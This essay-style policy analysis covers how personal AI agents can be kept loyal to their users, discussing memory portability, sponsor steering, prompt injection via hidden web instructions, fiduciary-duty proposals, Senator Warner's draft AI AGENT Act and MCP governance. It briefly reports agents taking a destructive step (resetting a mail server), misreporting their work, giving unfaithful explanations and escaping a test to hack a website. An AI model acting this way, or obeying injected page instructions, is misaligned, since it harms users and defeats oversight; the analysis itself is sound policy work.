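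Rivals have a strong reason to make switching easier. In March 2026, both Anthropic and Google offered ways to import memories from other assistants. In one simple method, the user asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored about them, then pastes the list into the new one. This works fairly well for plain facts, but the list has to be complete, and the user still has to reconnect email, calendars and shop accounts. Nobody yet has good evidence of how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory.

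An assistant's memory also makes its user more valuable to advertisers, because the information that helps it recommend a blender can also help a seller find likely buyers. ChatGPT's settings let people decide whether past chats and memory affect the ads they see.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

So far the danger has come from an agent's maker or sponsors, but hidden instructions on a web page (prompt injection) can turn even an honestly designed agent against its user. In Doctorow's terms, such an agent is clumsy rather than faithless, but the user may lose just as much money.

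An ordinary browser has a fairly simple defence against a malicious page. It keeps sites apart by address, so a script on news.example can't read the email open in the next tab. An agent that summarises the news and also answers email reads both, and may carry information from one to the other. Keeping sites completely apart would prevent this, but would also stop the agent from doing much of what people want, such as finding a flight and adding it to a calendar.

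A browser can check facts, such as a site's address or whether the user has just clicked, while an AI agent has to interpret language. An instruction such as "Send the receipt to this address" might be a normal step in a purchase or an attempt to steal information, and the words alone may not show which.

Developers have made progress by training models to ignore such instructions, scanning pages for them and asking the user before risky actions. Anthropic tried 123 attacks on its agent for Chrome in August 2025. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model in a different test, but still called this a meaningful risk. An attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages and needs only a few successes. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like fraud, would probably never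 be fully solved.

More confirmation screens would stop some attacks, but people tire of them, as they did of cookie banners. An agent that asks about every step also saves little time.

Milder manipulation is harder to classify. In the mock-shop experiments, sellers could win more sales by slightly rewording product descriptions to suit the agent's model. A description that includes an instruction to ignore other products is clearly an attack, but one that happens to contain phrases that sway the model is closer to ordinary marketing, even though the buyer may never read it.

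### Agents that people run themselves

The case for optimism is that people may not need to rely on a large company's agent. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computer or a rented one. The best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a task like buying a blender doesn't require the best model. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen sharply. Browser engines never became cheap in this way, which is why there are only three major ones.

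The steering experiments give this argument some support. In most of them, the model favoured sponsors because someone had instructed it to. The open models in *Just Ask for a Table* followed such instructions too, so publishing a model's weights doesn't ensure that it serves the user. But a person who runs the model also writes its instructions and can leave the sponsors out. They can also keep its memory in their own files and reuse it when they change models.

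Running an agent independently doesn't remove the preferences it picked up in training, so it might still recommend the same telephone company every time. It doesn't stop prompt injection either. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, became very popular in early 2026, and security researchers soon found hundreds of malicious add-ons for it. Google cited a similar problem as its reason for restricting Chrome extensions. Many OpenClaw users also connected it to a large company's closed model, which they didn't control.

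Agents could also give people features that browser makers withheld. Blocking overlays was difficult because someone had to judge which parts of a page were advertising, and language models are good at such judgements. An agent could return only the text of an article, refuse cookies on every banner, or find the privacy settings that a browser maker put under "Advanced". It could write a personal extension for someone who can't program. Dash wanted users to be able to change any page in any way, and an agent makes that realistic for people who would never write a filter rule.

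How much this helps depends on which browser the agent uses. If it reads a page through ordinary Chrome and removes the ads afterwards, Chrome has already contacted ads.example and sent its cookie. The user sees no ads but gets no protection from tracking. If the agent runs its own browser, it can block the request before it goes out, though websites may then refuse to serve the agent.

Most people will probably use whatever assistant comes with their phone, since few installed a pop-up blocker even when it was free. Independent agents could still help those people a little. Only a minority used uBlock Origin, but it showed everyone else what a browser could do. An independent agent could likewise show people what an assistant could do, for example by finding a cheaper blender that a sponsored assistant left out.

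## Proposals for keeping personal AI agents under their users' control

Several researchers and an American senator want rules that would keep AI assistants loyal to their users. Others want to make independent agents easier to build, or to give users a say in the technical standards agents rely on. The fights over browsers offer some evidence about each proposal, not all of it encouraging.

### A legal duty of loyalty

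Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that the companies behind AI agents should owe their users the kind of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. Their brief, for Stanford University's AI institute, would put the duty both on the company that trained the model and on the one that offers the agent to the public. These companies would have four obligations:

- They must disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent.
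- They must not let the agent steer people towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine those people's interests.
- They may use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in finance.

One of their examples is Amazon, which blocks other companies' shopping agents but sends its own to other shops. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon doesn't tell customers how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

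The fights over Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control support making loyalty to users a legal duty. But only about half of the sites that researchers could check honoured Global Privacy Control, even though it has a law behind it, so a legal duty would probably improve companies' behaviour without making all of them loyal.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health care and finance, where many professionals already owe such duties. Starting there makes the proposal more realistic, but at first it might not help someone who sends an agent to buy a blender.

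Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that the law governing human agents can simply be applied to AI agents. A human agent stays loyal partly for fear of losing money or a good reputation, and software has neither. The law also assumes one agent working for one client, whereas an AI agent's behavior may depend on several companies that separately train the model, run it, write its instructions and supply its tools. If the agent books an overpriced hotel, the user can't easily tell which company was responsible.

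AI agents are also unreliable. Cheong and colleagues describe one that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another told a researcher that it had deleted some names, although they were still in the text it was working from.

These are good reasons not to treat the software itself as a fiduciary, but the Stanford proposal puts the duty on companies, which do have money and reputations to lose. Loyalty also requires less of an agent than competence does. A company can refuse commissions from hotels even if its agent sometimes deletes the wrong email. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles imply. Cheong and colleagues themselves suggest that a statute could divide duties among the companies involved, as American law already does for investment advisers and the firms that hold their clients' money.

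A loyal agent could also become overbearing. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, considers a user who asks for advice on buying a vape. Erickson thinks a loyal agent should warn the user about the risks but still answer, and should refuse only egregious requests. Browsers do something similar when they warn people about a dangerous page but let them continue.

### Why an earlier version of the idea failed

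More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties to the people whose data they held. Academics debated the idea at length, but it never became law.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that the proposal to treat platforms as fiduciaries failed because platforms were a poor fit. Fiduciary law covers relationships in which someone entrusts a defined task to another person and becomes vulnerable by doing so. People don't usually use a social network that way. But companies market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, and encourage this kind of trust. Marks therefore thinks courts can start recognising fiduciary duties case by case, without waiting for new legislation.

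Genasci Smith and colleagues are less hopeful about the courts and think a new statute or regulation is necessary, because the law of agency requires the client to control the agent directly, and users don't control AI companies. Marks relies on a broader tradition in which judges look at how much trust one side invited, so both could be right. But case-by-case rulings could take many years, and companies might escape the duty by advertising their agents more modestly.

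Cheong and colleagues want companies to disclose that their agents are not fiduciaries, as some financial firms already do. Such a disclosure would be more honest than calling a product "your agent" and letting people assume it is a fiduciary, but it probably wouldn't protect them much. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels hardly reduced the chatbot's influence. Marks argues that companies shouldn't be able to escape their duties through standard terms of service, which would prevent them from using such a disclosure as an excuse.

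### Who would notice a breach?

A duty of loyalty does little for users if nobody can tell when a company breaks it. Users could see a pop-up in their browser, but when an agent books a hotel in return for a commission, the user sees only the booking. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that users can't see such breaches and that each one usually costs too little to be worth a lawsuit. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, but a company that deliberately steered its users would have little reason to report itself.

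Better records would help, but a list of the agent's actions wouldn't show the options it ignored, such as a cheaper blender. Asking the agent to explain its choice isn't reliable either. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations for their answers were plausible but left out what had influenced those answers.

Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing agents repeatedly. The experiments on sponsored flights and books found strong steering without looking inside the models. A regulator could send a commercial assistant the same shopping request hundreds of times and check whether it favoured sellers that paid its maker. Such tests would be better at catching frequent steering than misuse of data. webXray's audit of Google had the same limit.

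Cheong and colleagues suggest that if the company holds the evidence, a court could presume that it broke its duty unless it shows otherwise. The European Union's new product liability rules use presumptions in a similar way. I find this the most promising answer because a company that expected to have to defend its agent's choices would have a strong reason to keep proper records of them.

### The AI AGENT Act

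The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, combines a duty of loyalty with a right to use an agent. It would require online services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to provide an interface through which an agent could shop, post or change settings on the same terms as the user.

The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. The agent couldn't benefit at its user's expense, and its provider couldn't use the user's data for advertising or profiling. It would also have to keep records of what it did. Users couldn't waive these protections by accepting terms of service. A platform could set security standards and refuse agents that didn't meet them, but it would have to report each refusal to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

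Under Warner's draft, a platform would break the law if a change to its interface had "the purpose, or substantial effect" of unreasonably undermining agents' access, so the FTC wouldn't have to prove a motive. That would have mattered in the dispute over Manifest V3, where outsiders couldn't tell whether Google meant to weaken ad blockers.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the bill to a 1968 ruling that made America's telephone monopoly let customers attach their own devices to its network. California's law requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal is a more recent precedent for legislating what a user agent must do.

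Goodman has several doubts about the bill. Nobody yet knows how to produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. An agent also has to guess what its user wants, and a wrong guess can look just like favouritism. On the first problem, Goodman argues that a legal requirement can push companies and researchers to develop the missing technology, if the government has the capacity to support them.

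The FTC's independence is a harder problem. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the registration requirement may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. A politicised agency could favour some agents and obstruct others. Critics of Google's Web Environment Integrity worried similarly about who would approve people's browsers. Under Warner's draft, even someone who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider and would have to register before using the new interfaces, though the FTC could make this a simple declaration.

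Platforms can also object on security grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that forcing platforms to admit agents could give attackers more ways in. On 21 July, the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The bill also doesn't settle who pays for an agent's honest mistakes, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected when they asked for "a good hotel in New York".

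The bill would give a company like Perplexity another way to reach Amazon's customers, but it would not directly settle disputes like the one between the two companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it assumes that agents will enter through a separate "door" and doesn't address agents that operate the user's own browser. The bill was before the Senate's commerce committee when the firm wrote its analysis. Congress never passed a related bill on social media that Warner introduced in 2019.

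### A standard role for AI agents

In *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, Nottingham argues that AI agents need an agreed role, as browsers have. Without one, he says, neither users nor websites know what to expect of an agent, which could do almost anything with a person's data or a publisher's articles. He suggests standard tools with built-in limits and shared rules for permissions. For example, an agent might be able to check whether its user is free on Tuesday without reading the rest of the calendar.

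Nottingham warns that putting each agent in a sandbox wouldn't be enough, because if every agent could ask for intrusive permissions, people would get tired of the requests and agree to them. Limits shared by all agents would stop some requests from reaching the user.

The W3C TAG's note on user agents, which covers AI systems, describes some duties such a role might include. When an agent acts in ways its user can't easily see, Capadisli expects it to show which sources it relied on, what it did and what happened. A product that doesn't clearly separate its own content from the web's must also meet the duties for both. An assistant that blends web pages and its maker's suggestions into one answer would therefore owe its user loyalty throughout that answer.

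But AI companies may not need standards bodies as much as browser makers do. A browser that ignored W3C's standards would display many pages badly, whereas an AI agent can work with pages that follow no standard. Even browser makers ignored the 1997 rule against third-party cookies. Nottingham also accepts that companies have an understandable reason to resist early limits, because everyone is still finding out what AI agents can do.

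Agents' makers need access to websites. A publisher that knew what a standard agent would do with its articles would have less reason to block it. Nottingham adds that a clear role could help companies avoid heavier regulation. These incentives might persuade a small company, but Google or Amazon could probably negotiate access on its own terms.

The law could do more by making a standard compulsory, as California did with Global Privacy Control. Warner's draft would require NIST, the American government's standards agency, to identify or write standards for showing that a user has authorised an agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't require companies to follow those standards. They propose letting an agent register with the FTC only if it follows them.

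### Agents that belong to their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, would rather change who controls the agent. They expect large companies to build "platform agents" that serve the company's interests. They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for their users and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They recommend three kinds of help:

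- **Public access to models and computing power.** Governments would pay for capable models that no platform owns, and for affordable computers to run them on.
- **Open standards.** Agents would carry credentials that identify someone who can answer for what they do. Clearing houses, like those that handle card payments, would watch for fraud and collusion between agents.
- **Competition rules.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking people's agents, and might make them provide an interface for agents to use.

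uBlock Origin shows why all this might be necessary, since Google could remove it from Chrome however well it served its users. Kapoor and colleagues worry that the owners of AI models could do the same to independent agents. Meta and Google release some models for anyone to download, but their licences could forbid agents that draw revenue away from them. Chinese companies also publish strong models, but have to follow their government's rules.

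Kapoor and colleagues admit that a company selling agent advocates might later be tempted to turn them into platform agents. They also acknowledge that earlier attempts to take power from large platforms often failed, and that many people may prefer the convenience of a big company's agent. But they argue that agents can weaken one of the platforms' main advantages. Someone who leaves a social network normally loses touch with the people on it, but an agent could combine messages from several networks in one place.

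### Who would pay for an independent agent?

Independent browsers have struggled financially, and Mozilla still relies on Google for most of its revenue. An independent agent would be more expensive to provide than an ad blocker. Another uBlock Origin user costs its developer almost nothing, but an AI agent uses computing power every time it acts. The cost is also hard to predict. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which the amount of text a model processed for the same coding task varied up to 30-fold between attempts.

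Subscriptions are the obvious answer. Warner's draft explicitly allows agents' providers to charge users, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the draft's ban on using people's data for advertising to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees. That shift would remove the clearest conflict of interest, but people who can't afford to pay might be left with whatever agents advertisers could still fund.

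A flat fee also creates a smaller conflict of interest. The company keeps more of the money if its agent does less work, perhaps by checking three shops when it could have checked ten. Cheong and colleagues count it as disloyal for a provider to secretly give lower-paying users fewer resources. Users could avoid the conflict by paying for the computing power themselves, but most won't want to manage that.

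Public money could cover the cost of training models, which is probably too high for volunteers. But people might then wonder whether an agent would help them dispute a tax bill with the government. Publishing the models would reduce this worry, since anyone could run a copy outside the government's control. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect many people to build their own agents, but hope small companies will use open models to build agents for them. That seems the most realistic version of their plan, though these companies would still need enough paying customers.

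### Who controls the connections between agents and services?

Even a well-funded independent agent has to connect to other companies' services. Many agents now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A restaurant-booking service, for example, can run a server that lists its functions, such as finding a table or making a booking. The agent reads the list, chooses a function and sends a request in the protocol's format.

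OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted MCP within months. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Gamba and colleagues worry that the new foundation will settle important questions about users' power as purely technical matters, which they think Google did with Manifest V3.

Such choices can affect security. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the first version of MCP had no built-in way to check what an agent was authorised to do. Later versions added one but made it optional, so some developers left it out. MCP also does not limit how companies use the data that passes through it.

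Gamba and colleagues say that users' organisations have no formal standing in the Agentic AI Foundation, and its membership terms largely support this. The foundation guarantees a seat on its governing board to each of its eight Platinum members, which pay at least $350,000. Gamba and colleagues list them as Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members, which pay at least $200,000, can put forward candidates for a shared elected seat. Non-profit groups can join free as Associates, but they have no vote and no representation on the board.

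Consumer Reports, a large American consumer organisation, joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate in 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. So at least one group representing consumers can propose working groups there, but it can't vote against the companies.

The foundation has a reasonable defence. Anthropic could have kept control of MCP but gave it to an organisation that includes its rivals. Anyone can read the specification, propose changes to it and run their own software with it, and the project publishes notes from its maintainers' meetings. *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that the foundation had 247 members by August. The foundation's membership terms give Platinum members influence over strategy, policy and the approval of new projects, which isn't the same as deciding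 each change to MCP. Gamba and colleagues go further than those terms when they say that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals.

Users' groups might not achieve much with a vote. EFF was a member of W3C but still lost the dispute over copy protection. Gamba and colleagues therefore propose, in addition to seats for users' representatives, a formal way to challenge a decision on the grounds that it harms users, and records of agents' actions that outsiders can read. If EFF had been able to appeal on those grounds, W3C would at least have had to answer its argument about independent browser makers.

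An open protocol also doesn't guarantee open agents. Gamba and colleagues point out that most agents run on their providers' servers, and the provider decides which services they can contact, much as Google decides what extensions can do in Chrome.

### Moving an agent's memory

People can switch agents more easily if they can take their information with them. Capadisli counts this portability as part of a user agent's duty of loyalty. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to apply existing data-portability laws to AI agents from the start.

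Goodman traces such rights to America's Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made phone companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched. A phone number works the same way on every network, but an agent's memory may not work the same way in every agent. Plain facts are fairly easy to transfer, but things an agent has learned from hundreds of small corrections, such as how blunt its user likes to be with a landlord, are harder to move, especially if the agent never recorded them separately.

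Warner's draft might help here, although it doesn't mention agents' memories. It counts AI services among the platforms it covers, so a company whose assistant has more than 50 million American users would have to let a rival's agent use it. With the user's permission, the new agent could then sign in to the old one and collect what it found. But the draft gives an agent no more access than its user has, so a company could withhold the most useful part of the memory by never showing it to users.

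A right to see everything an agent has stored about its user would close much of that gap. It would also create a security risk, because a complete copy might include medical details, private messages and information about other people. A thief who tricked someone into exporting it would get all of that at once. Phone companies have a similar problem with criminals who transfer other people's numbers. They check customers' identities more carefully but still let them switch companies.
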